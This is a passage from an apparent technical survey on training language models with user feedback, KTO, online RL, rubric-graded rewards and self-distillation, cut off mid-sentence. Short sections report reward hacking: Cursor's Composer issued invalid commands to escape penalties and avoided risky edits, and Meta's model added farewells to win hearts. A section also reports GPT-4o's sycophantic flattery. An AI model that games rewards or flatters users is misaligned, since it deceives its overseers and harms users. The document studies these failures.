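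A developer who has a reference answer can also do without both the rubric and the judge. In VeriFree and RLPR, both from 2025, the policy writes out its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then assigns to the reference answer. Good reasoning should make the right answer more likely. VeriFree uses the probability of the whole reference, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A single unlikely token can make this product very small. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.08, while three at 0.9 give 0.73. RLPR therefore averages the token probabilities, which gives 0.63 and 0.9 for the same examples. It also subtracts the score that the reference gets without any reasoning, so that reasoning is rewarded only for making the reference more likely. Both methods avoid the cost and the biases of a judge, and they give partial credit where an exact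 match would give 0. They suit short answers better than long ones, because a long reference is only one of many good texts, and much of its probability depends on phrasing. The probability of "150" after the reasoning would be a useful reward for the bicarbonate question, but the probability of one particular story about a bear would mostly measure how closely the policy's plan matches that author's choices.

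## Rewards from users' reactions

Users often realize what a rubric should have required only after they see the work they asked for. But they rarely give scores. They write "still doesn't work", repeat the request in other words, or keep the code and ask for something else. To train on these reactions, a developer has to decide what each one implies about the preceding work.

### Reading the next message as a verdict

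In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied public logs of conversations with chatbots. Besides praise, they distinguish four kinds of negative feedback: the user rephrases the request, points out a mistake, explains how to correct it, or asks for something the answer left out. In the 109 conversations that they labeled by hand, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise. When GPT-4o-mini labeled messages automatically, it chose correctly between positive, negative and no feedback for only 55% of them.

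In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team use conversations between a coding assistant and senior software engineers at their company. They divide each conversation into rounds, each with one user message and the assistant's complete response. A Qwen model labels each user message as positive, neutral or negative about the assistant's work in the previous round. The model has to cite words from the message as evidence and lean toward neutral if the message is ambiguous. For a negative label, it also gives a reason, such as a faulty implementation or a misunderstanding.

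The judge's instructions cover many borderline cases. "Okay, next let's test Scenario B" counts as neutral, because "okay" may only mark the start of a new task. "Did you forget to add the index?" counts as negative, even though it is phrased as a question. An error message is negative if it came from running the assistant's code, and neutral if the assistant had asked the user to send it.

A separate label records whether the reaction was fair. In one of the team's examples, a user glances at a function that has no stopping condition and says it looks fine. The judge labels the message positive because the user expressed approval, but unreasonable so that training doesn't treat the buggy code as a good example. In another, the user complains that the assistant can't read a file that a different program has locked.

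The data contain 125,528 trajectories (whole conversations, including the assistant's actions) and 535,737 labeled rounds. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the rounds are neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, or roughly 82,000 complaints and 14,000 approvals. People usually move on to their next request when one succeeds, so a neutral label is weak evidence either way. Complaints are clearer, and the judge was highly confident about 81.8% of them, compared with 18.7% of the neutral messages. Faulty implementation accounts for 56.6% of the complaints and misunderstanding for 21.1%.

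The judge considered 98.9% of the users' evaluations reasonable. That figure may be too high, because the judge reads only summaries of the assistant's tool calls and would often miss a bug that the engineer missed. The reported average share of negative rounds was 60.8% in failed conversations and 7.6% in successful ones. However, the judge labels the rounds and the whole conversation in a single pass, so the agreement between these labels is weak evidence that either is correct.

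### Learning from praised and rejected work

Ordinary fine-tuning on these conversations would teach the policy to imitate everything the assistant did, including the work that users rejected. Reweighted fine-tuning instead multiplies each token's contribution to the loss by a weight $w$ that depends on the label of its passage:

$$\text{loss} = -\,w \,\log \pi(\text{token} \mid \text{preceding text})$$

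By default, the Qwen team gives praised passages a weight of 1.2, neutral ones 1.0 and rejected ones 0.8. The team also tried other weights for rejected passages and averaged the results over three SWE-bench benchmarks.

| Weight on rejected passages | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 0 (discard them) | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 1.0 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 41.8% |

Discarding the rejected passages was worse than imitating them in full, probably because most of the work in them is sound. An agent that edits the wrong button may still have found the right file, used its tools correctly and written working code. With a weight of 0, the policy learns nothing from these correct steps. This doesn't explain why a weight of 0.5 did even worse than 0, so some of the variation may be noise.

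Reweighting also can't make the policy less likely to repeat a mistake, because even a weight of 0 only removes the example. DPO can, but it needs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. The logs contain only 9,253 such pairs, from cases where the assistant corrected rejected work and the user accepted the correction.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, removed the need for pairs. Their method learns from single answers that someone has labeled good or bad. Its full name, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. KTO starts from DPO's score without the factor β:

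$$r = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It then compares this score with a reference point $z$ to give the answer a value, which training tries to raise:

$$v = \begin{cases} \sigma(\beta(r - z)) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \sigma(\beta(z - r)) & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z$ is the average of $r$ over the policy's own answers, so it measures how far the policy has drifted overall from the reference model. KTO estimates it roughly by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. Suppose β = 1 and the policy has doubled the probability of a good answer, so that $r$ is about 0.69. The answer's value rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if $z$ is 0, but stays at 0.5 if $z$ has also risen to 0.69. To make progress, the policy therefore has to learn what distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

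The shape of this function also limits the damage from wrong labels. An example's effect on the policy depends on the slope of $\sigma$, which is 0.25 at its steepest and about 0.007 when $\beta(r-z)$ is −5. A user's praise therefore has almost no effect if the policy now assigns the answer a very low probability. In DPO, by contrast, a labeled pair that contradicts the policy's scores by the same margin has 99% of its maximum possible effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that KTO may also ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn.

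In experiments on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or exceeded DPO. With one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still did better than DPO after 90% of the good examples were discarded and the rest were given more weight. Another test used only one answer per prompt, so the training data contained no pairs. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's outputs to the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO trained on the full data. That difference is within the margin of error, but KTO used 72% less data.

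Standard KTO gives one label to a whole answer, but a long coding conversation can contain praised, rejected and neutral work. The Qwen team's version, Span-KTO, divides the conversation into spans, each containing the assistant's work on one request. It sums the log-ratios of a span's tokens to get $r$ and uses a running average over spans as $z$. The KTO loss applies to praised and rejected spans, while the policy learns from neutral spans by ordinary imitation.

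This method combines feedback on outcomes with a preference-style loss closely related to DPO's. Users have often run or inspected the work they react to, so the labels contain information about whether it succeeded. But the policy learns from stored conversations instead of producing new rollouts.

Span-KTO raised the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 59.8%, while reweighting added only one point. On Aone-bench, an internal benchmark, Span-KTO raised the share from 14.8% to 28.1%. The training conversations came from the same company's engineers, so some of that larger gain may reflect the model's familiarity with their kind of work. On OctoBench, which tests how well an agent follows the instructions of the software it runs in, reweighting scored nearly as high as Span-KTO (67.0% against 67.4%), and ordinary fine-tuning scored 62.3%.

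The policy also behaved better on tasks it failed to solve. A judge agent scored it 34.5% higher on efficiency and 26.5% higher on communication than the model trained with ordinary fine-tuning, although these two categories made up only 7% of the users' complaints.

Complaints seem to supply much of the useful signal. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving more weight to the rarer kind of example, which here would mean weighting praise about six to nine times as heavily as complaints. The Qwen team tried weighting complaints 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 times as heavily as praise, and equal weighting worked best.

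### What the wording of a complaint adds

Liu and colleagues had less success with KTO on public chat logs. With labels from LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots, a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model did not improve on a benchmark of short questions, and its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, a set of harder requests from real users. A Mistral model improved on both benchmarks. One problem was that praise on LMSYS often came from users who were pleased that a model had complied with their attempts to get around its safety training. Engineers who want their own code to work have less reason to praise a model for that.

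A label of "negative" also leaves out the user's explanation. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite rejected answers using the user's complaint, then trained models to imitate the rewrites. Vicuna scored 6.86 on the short questions after this training, compared with 6.38 after training on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from scratch, but its WildBench score was lower, at 23.4 compared with 28.0. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, and that learning to infer unspoken wishes makes a model follow such requests less closely.

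Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. They kept only feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question, which excluded personal preferences such as wanting a vegan version of a recipe. On 1,000 real examples, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a Gemini model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

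In the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, a stronger Gemini model was given the request but not the complaint. It preferred the fixed answer in 34% of these cases for the Gemini revisions and 54% for the Qwen ones. An automated judge can therefore penalize the correction that the user asked for.

The figures for real conversations are uncertain because the automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed agreed poorly with human judgments (kappa of 0.24). The check was much more reliable on answers with deliberately inserted errors (kappa of 0.81). On those answers, feedback raised the repair rate from 86.3% to 95.6% for the Gemini model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for Qwen3-8B. The judge chose the repaired answer in 54.6% of the relevant cases for Gemini and 80.9% for Qwen3-8B, so the blind spot exists at least for revisions by Gemini, the stronger model.

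In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train models from users' replies, without labels. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with a full sentence and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." With this reply added to the context, the model assigns a lower probability to the extra words in its answer, and training lowers their probability for the original prompt too. Training on 14,000 real conversations raised Qwen3-8B's score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 83.9% to 85.0%. The gain is small, but it doesn't depend on a judge's taste because a program scores the test.

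User reactions can also supplement a verified outcome. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) keeps task completion as the main reward and uses each user message only to assess the work just before it. With simulated users, this gave better average results across nine domains than rewarding outcomes alone. The gains were concentrated in telecom tasks, where users' reactions were especially informative, and results worsened in some domains.

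### Training on a live product

A company with enough users can collect reactions to the current version of its model and update it within hours. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

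$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by staying silent unless the chance is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

According to Daily Dose of DS, Cursor described a similar system for its coding agent, Composer, in March 2026. The rewards come from signs such as whether the user keeps an edit or sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that a new version can be ready every five hours, after automated tests for regressions. In an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions, the new model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. It also responded 10.3%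 faster, which may account for some of the improvement in users' reactions.

Cursor's agent, Composer, learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent had issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor now counts these examples as failures. The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. Both methods exploited the rules that turned users' reactions into rewards and didn't depend on fooling the users. They could therefore work even if people trying to get work done are harder to fool than a benchmark, as Jackson and colleagues argue.

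Meta trained on a much rarer signal, the heart that users of its chatbot can attach to a response. About 0.1% of messages receive one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million responses to predict which would get a heart. The reward model's average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had observed in live tests. The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, using three different weights for the hearts, and tested each version on at least a million user prompts.

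| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Responses became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even when the user typed only "ok" or gibberish.

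People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a reaction, such as copying an answer, as depending on both whether the user likes the answer and whether they act on that opinion. Suppose 60% of users like a response and one in 500 of those leaves a heart, for a rate of 0.12%. If a farewell raises that to one in 250, the rate doubles even though the same share of users like the response. Likewise, a missing heart doesn't mean that the user disliked the response.

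### When approval and benefit come apart

Some of what the heart model learned reflected users' feelings but not necessarily the quality of the answers. It was poor at telling factual responses from false ones. It also tended to penalize justified refusals, and Meta relied on the separate safety reward to offset this.

OpenAI ran into a similar conflict with an update to GPT-4o, which it finished releasing in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. It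 also believes that user ratings can favor agreeable answers. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none was designed to track sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive reactions and released it. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because its measures included the same thumbs ratings that had gone into the reward, so if users like flattery, both the reward and the test will favor it.

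Later evidence suggests that the problem goes beyond flattery. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might disempower users in ways they would regret. Such conversations were relatively rare, but those with moderate or severe potential for harm received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than usual. The paper acknowledges that people may genuinely want to defer to an assistant.

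Users' approval is a better indication of whether a response helped them when they can see the result before they react. A programmer finds out within seconds if a page crashes, but someone who asks whether to leave a job or confront a relative reacts to how the advice sounds, because its consequences may take months to appear. Approval also doesn't measure harm to other people, such as when a user praises a chatbot for helping with something it should have refused.

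After withdrawing the update, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which is harder to measure. Han and colleagues found that new users had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week for each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of responses they marked with a heart on the first day. But they warn that very long-term signals such as retention are hard to predict from individual responses. People may also return to a chatbot because they have come to depend on it, so even an accurate prediction of retention would be an uncertain measure of benefit.

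## How scores and messages become changes in the model

A web application can run to thousands of tokens, and one wrong token can stop it from working. Standard GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so training on a failed attempt makes the working code less likely along with the faulty line. Over many rollouts these misplaced penalties partly cancel out, because the probability of code that appears in both good and bad attempts rises about as much as it falls. But each attempt takes a lot of compute, and if every attempt gets the same score, the policy learns nothing. Developers can grade partial success more finely, aim the update at the part of the output that failed, or train on the text of an error message or critique without first converting it to a score.

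### Rewards for partial success

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, tried the first two of these remedies on web applications. Their policy, Ant Group's Ling-3.0-Flash, writes a complete interactive page from a user's request. Claude Opus 4.8 then judges the code against a rubric of things the page should do. The reward depends on how far the application gets:

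$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if there is no page or its code is invalid} \\ 0.1 & \text{if the code is valid but crashes} \\ 0.2 + 0.8\,(1 - P) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $P$ is the sum of the penalties for unmet criteria, capped just below 1. Each penalty depends on what the criterion concerns and how badly the application fails it.

| Criterion | Missing entirely | Present but unusable | Minor flaw |
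|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Rule or calculation | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Visible output | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at one request. The first has invalid code, and the second crashes. The third runs, but two of its core features are unusable, so $P$ is 0.5. The fourth, which is the best, has an unusable chart and a small flaw in a rule, so $P$ is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.1. The mean reward is 0.405.

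| Attempt | Graded reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid code | 0 | −0.405 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes | 0.1 | −0.305 | 0 | 0 |
| Two unusable core features | 0.6 | 0.195 | 0 | 0 |
| Two lesser faults | 0.92 | 0.515 | 0 | 0 |

An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 only to an application that meets every criterion. None of these attempts does, so all receive 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group, even though one attempt is nearly finished. The graded reward gives each attempt a different advantage. Jin and colleagues also divide by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantages but not their order.

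Some of the numbers chosen for the formula have odd effects. The penalty for three missing core features already exceeds the cap on $P$, so an application missing three gets the same score as one missing ten. The team doesn't divide the penalties by the number of criteria, so an application built for a long request is more likely to reach the cap than one built for a short request. A syntax error gives a reward of 0 even if the page would still load, which is lower than the reward for a crash.

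Jin and colleagues tested the rewards on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of such applications. Fine-tuning on example answers had already raised the policy's pass rate from 9.05% to 26.85%. Reinforcement learning with the all-or-nothing reward barely changed it, to 27.00%, while the graded reward raised it to 33.00%. The choice of training prompts may have slightly favored the graded reward. The team picked 3,626 of 55,000 requests that were still hard for the policy and on which its attempts differed in quality, and few attempts at hard requests will meet every criterion.

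This judge reads the code but never runs it, unlike the Qwen team's interactive judge, so a "crash" is its prediction. If it misreads a working program, it will give the program 0.1, and this will happen most often with unusual code. The benchmark has its own scoring procedure, however, so the improvement can't just be higher scores from the training judge.

### Aiming the update at faulty code

For each unmet criterion, the judge also quotes the code that seems responsible. A program finds the quotation in the page and traces the functions, variables and event handlers connected to it. Training then uses these locations to adjust how strongly the advantage affects each token.

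In a rollout with a negative advantage, the quoted code gets a weight of 3, connected code 1.5 and everything else 1. Multiplying the crashing attempt's advantage of −0.305 by these weights gives −0.915 for the quoted code, about −0.46 for connected code and −0.305 for the rest. In a rollout with a positive advantage, code without a diagnosed fault gets a weight of 1.2, while quoted and connected code get 1. The best attempt has an advantage of 0.515, so its code without a diagnosed fault gets 0.618 and its quoted and connected code gets 0.515.

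Training thus makes even the faulty parts of a good attempt more likely, though less so than the rest. As an alternative, the team also tried making diagnosed code less likely wherever it appears.

| Training | Pass rate on MiniAppBench |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.85% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 27.00% |
| Graded reward | 33.00% |
| Graded reward, faulty code always penalized | 37.00% |
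| Graded reward with fault weights | 41.25% |

Penalizing faults everywhere helped, but less than the version that takes the sign of the advantage into account. According to Jin and colleagues, the constant penalty can override the comparison within the group. A diagnosis compares a piece of code with a criterion, while an advantage compares a whole attempt with the policy's other attempts. Suppose the best attempt has a sorting function that mishandles ties, and the other three have no working sorting function. Lowering the probability of the flawed function moves the policy away from the nearest it has come to a correct one. The fault locations are also only probable, so the penalized code may be sound. In a good attempt, such a mistake would make the policy less likely to produce working code.

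The fault weights don't average 1 and make the updates larger overall, which probably accounts for some of their 8.25-point gain. A run that put the same weights on randomly chosen code would separate this effect from the benefit of knowing where the faults are. Each pass rate is an average over eight evaluations, but seemingly of only one training run. The full method improved five of the benchmark's six categories but lowered the pass rate on tools from 31.58% to 24.14%.

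Missing features are a problem for any method that locates faults by quoting code, because there is no faulty code to quote. The judge is told not to invent quotations, and if it can't locate any of an application's faults, every token keeps a weight of 1. Missing features also carry the largest penalties, so the method is least precise for the faults that reduce the reward most.

The method requires little of the policy, but it needs a strong judge that can trace a visible fault back to its cause. The policy does have to produce attempts that differ in quality, because otherwise their advantages are zero and a weight of 3 has no effect.

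### Turning an error message into an advantage

When a program fails, there is usually an error message as well as a score of 0. The message may show that line 73 divided by zero and which input caused it. Hübotter and colleagues use this text in a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. SDPO uses the same model as both student and teacher, but includes the message in the teacher's prompt.

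1. The policy writes an attempt.
2. The environment runs it and returns a message.
3. The model rereads the attempt with the message in view, and computes how probable each token would now be. It doesn't write a new attempt.
4. Training moves the policy's probabilities without the message toward those with it.

The difference between the two sets of probabilities acts as an advantage, which takes a few lines to show. At one position in the attempt, let $p(v)$ be the policy's probability for a possible next token $v$, and $q(v)$ the probability with the message in view. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

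$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Training changes $p$ and holds $q$ fixed. Differentiating the sum gives two terms. One of them is the total change in the policy's probabilities, which is zero because they always add up to 1. This leaves

$$\nabla \text{KL} = \sum_v p(v)\, \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\; \nabla \log p(v)$$

To reduce the divergence, training moves in the opposite direction, which turns the fraction upside down. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes $\log p(v)$ in proportion to the token's advantage, averaged over the policy's own choices. The two updates have the same form if

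$$A(v) = \log q(v) - \log p(v)$$

A token's advantage is therefore the change in its log-probability when the model sees the message.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." If the plus sign's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 after the model reads the feedback, its advantage is log(0.3/0.9), or −1.10. If the probability of a closing bracket, which would have been correct there, rises from 0.05 to 0.6, the bracket's advantage is 2.48, so the policy also learns from a token it didn't write. The function's name is about as likely as before, so its advantage is close to zero.

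In practice, Hübotter and colleagues compute these advantages for the 100 most likely tokens at each position and use a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. When they used the latest version of the policy as the teacher, training eventually diverged and accuracy peaked at 36.1%, compared with about 50% when the teacher changed slowly and 48.8% when it didn't change at all.

The main experiment used 131 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO, which matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many attempts. Training used a random half of the problems' tests and the final score used all of them, so the figures measure progress on these problems rather than performance on new ones.

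SDPO uses different information from GRPO and gives each token its own advantage. To separate these two effects, the team averaged SDPO's advantages over each attempt, so that every token got the same value, as in GRPO. This version still did better than GRPO, and separate advantages for each token did better again. Accuracy also depended on what the teacher was given. In slightly shorter runs, it was 39.9% with only the failed program's output, 42.6% with only a correct solution that the policy had found in the same group, and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered accuracy to 44.5%, because the teacher then tended to stay close to it.

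On science questions and tool use, where the environment returned only a score, the team showed the teacher a correct attempt from the same group in place of an error message. SDPO averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Roughly two thirds of that lead came from one of the ten combinations of model and task, chemistry with Olmo3-7B, where SDPO reached 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. GRPO was ahead in three of the ten.

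This variant needs at least one success in the group, but error messages can help before any attempt succeeds. On nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solves, SDPO, run separately on each problem, found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a long conversation containing the earlier feedback. On most of the hard problems tested, the teacher also failed to produce a solution when it first saw the feedback, but its small corrections were useful as they accumulated over many updates.

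SDPO requires a model that can work out from a message what it should have written. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO. SDPO also depends on the quality of the message, because the reward doesn't appear in the loss and nothing corrects the update if the message is misleading. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) observes that even an accurate message can lead to a bad update, because the model may misjudge the cause of the error. For example, a program can crash in line 73 because of a bad value computed in line 12.

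### What the teacher should see

Later work has been less favorable to self-distillation. Most of it concerns mathematics, where the teacher is usually given a worked solution instead of an error message. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, checked whether the token-level signal falls on the mistakes. They marked the errors in wrong answers to logic puzzles and mathematics problems, then compared the changes in probability at those errors with the changes in correct passages. When the teacher had a worked solution, the changes were little larger at errors than elsewhere. Averaged over whole answers, the signal didn't reliably distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

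The signal improved greatly when a model first used the same solution to write a critique that quoted the faulty sentences, and the teacher then received the critique. The teacher's probabilities changed most at the errors, and it gave less probability to the mistaken text. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error is a search, which a model can carry out while writing but not while only assigning probabilities to a finished text. The signal depends heavily on the quality of the critique. GPT-5.2 quoted a sentence close to a real error in 57% to 67% of the wrong answers. Qwen3-1.7B, criticizing its own work, did so in only about a fifth, and its critiques gave a much weaker signal.

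*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) found a similar gap. On problems that Qwen3 models could almost never solve, seeing a worked solution raised the teacher's accuracy from at most 3% to between 41% and 64%. Yet when asked whether partial answers were correct so far, the teacher recognized only 13% to 25.5% of the flawed ones as wrong. Students often learned as much or more from a teacher that saw only the problem as from one that also saw the solution. The large gains came from using a teacher with "thinking" mode on to train a student with it off. A fair test of self-distillation therefore needs a control in which the teacher gets no extra information.

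An error message identifies something that went wrong, so it may suit the method better than a solution does. The evidence is mixed. In Hübotter and colleagues' own coding runs, a solution alone helped slightly more than the program's output alone. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the field, describes a mathematics experiment in which Kara and Ersoy compared a critique with the reference solution. The critique copied the correct steps of an attempt and rewrote only the wrong ones. Training with the critique led to accuracy 5.27 points higher than training with the solution. The solution changed the teacher's probabilities at every token, even in steps that were already correct.

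A teacher that knows the answer also gives less probability to words of hesitation, such as "wait" and "maybe", so the student learns to drop them. In the science experiments, SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, which Hübotter and colleagues regard as more efficient reasoning. On long mathematics problems, hesitation is often useful because the model reconsiders a step at that point. *STEPS* (2026) tried more than twelve configurations of SDPO and a related method on such problems, and found that answers became shorter and accuracy fell. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), the score of a model with only its original training dropped to 0 within 20 steps of SDPO.

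Robert and Qader also worry that self-distillation reduces variety. They cite measurements by Nicolicioiu and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, in which self-distillation raised the success rate of single attempts from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The policy had become more reliable on the approaches it already favored and had lost some of the others. That loss would matter more in writing or research, where people want several different good answers.

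Part of the difficulty is unavoidable, because the student never sees what the teacher saw. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that with one common form of the loss, the student can at best learn the average of the teacher's predictions over all the hidden texts that could have come with the prompt. Suppose half the hidden solutions to a kind of problem use a loop and half use recursion. The teacher predicts the approach in the solution it sees with certainty, while the student learns to give each approach half the probability. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) describes a practical failure of this kind. Models that search for information often did better with feedback in the prompt, but training didn't reliably preserve the improvement when the feedback was removed.

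For open-ended tasks, the hidden text can be a rubric. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), which uses medical and scientific questions, shows the criteria to the teacher and removes the judge from training. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) recommends a similar method because it keeps the criteria separate instead of adding them into one score. For example, a model that sees the bicarbonate rubric should assign a much higher probability to "150" than to "780" at the point where the answer gives the dose. Without a judge, however, no one checks whether the finished answer meets the criteria. The method relies on the teacher to apply every criterion at the right place without being asked to look for it, and Maniparambil and colleagues found that teachers did this badly with worked solutions.

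A developer can also insert a short hint at the point in a rollout where the model could have done better. *Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor does this for its coding agent. The teacher is the model with the hint, and the student is the model without it. Cursor uses the method for local faults such as a bad tool call or a confusing explanation. Something still has to find the fault and write the hint, but the teacher doesn't have to search a long session for the fault.

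### Learning from a second attempt

SDPO never finds out whether the teacher's corrections would have led to a good answer. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, have the policy write the corrected answer and score it. The policy makes a first attempt, a larger model criticizes it, and the policy tries again with the critique in view. Training then makes the second attempt more or less likely as a response to the original prompt, without the critique. The advantage of second attempt $i$ is

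$$A_i = R(\text{second attempt } i) - \text{average reward of the first attempts}$$

The choice of average affects how much the policy learns. Suppose one of four first attempts succeeds and, thanks to the critiques, all four second attempts do. Subtracting the second attempts' own average gives each of them an advantage of zero, so the policy would learn nothing from them when the critiques worked best. Subtracting the first attempts' average of 0.25 instead gives each second attempt an advantage of 0.75.

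Song and colleagues also tested training the policy to predict the critique, in addition to ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy can then learn from every word of the critique of a failed attempt, even if no attempt succeeds. The trained model can also criticize and revise its own answers when people use it. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's scores after training, on first attempts made without feedback.

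| Task | GRPO | GRPO over both attempts | Learning from second attempts | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, 1–10) | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing, 1–10) | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Adding critiques and second attempts to ordinary reinforcement learning taught the policy to use critiques, but on most of these tasks it did little to improve first attempts. The new methods helped most where the test resembled the training tasks. Gains were smaller on WritingBench, which is the more demanding writing test because the models had trained only on stories. Language models scored both writing benchmarks, so the improvement there is in a model judge's ratings of the texts.

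When Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, learning from second attempts worked less well, which shows that the content of the critiques matters. But the critic had 235 billion parameters and the policy had 8 billion, so some of what the policy learned may be the larger model's knowledge. The comparison doesn't show that a critic of the policy's own size would be good enough.

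This approach still needs a reward for the second attempt and a policy able to act on criticism. It also requires an extra attempt and a critique for each rollout, whereas SDPO only reprocesses text the policy has already written. A subtler risk arises when a critique supplies a fact, such as a date, that the policy could not have produced itself. The second attempt will include the date, and training will reward the policy for stating it without the critique. That is fine for this question, but on the next one the policy may state a date just as confidently when no critique has supplied it.

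### Training on feedback without a reward

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues against turning feedback into numbers. The comments "redundant but correct" and "compact but with many typos" might both become 0.8, although they call for different changes. The paper's feedback-conditional policy treats feedback as part of the prompt. Developers collect answers and comments on them, then train the model to reproduce each answer when its comment comes before the question. Bad answers stay in the data with their criticism. To get a good answer, developers put praise before a new question.

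In probability terms, the model learns

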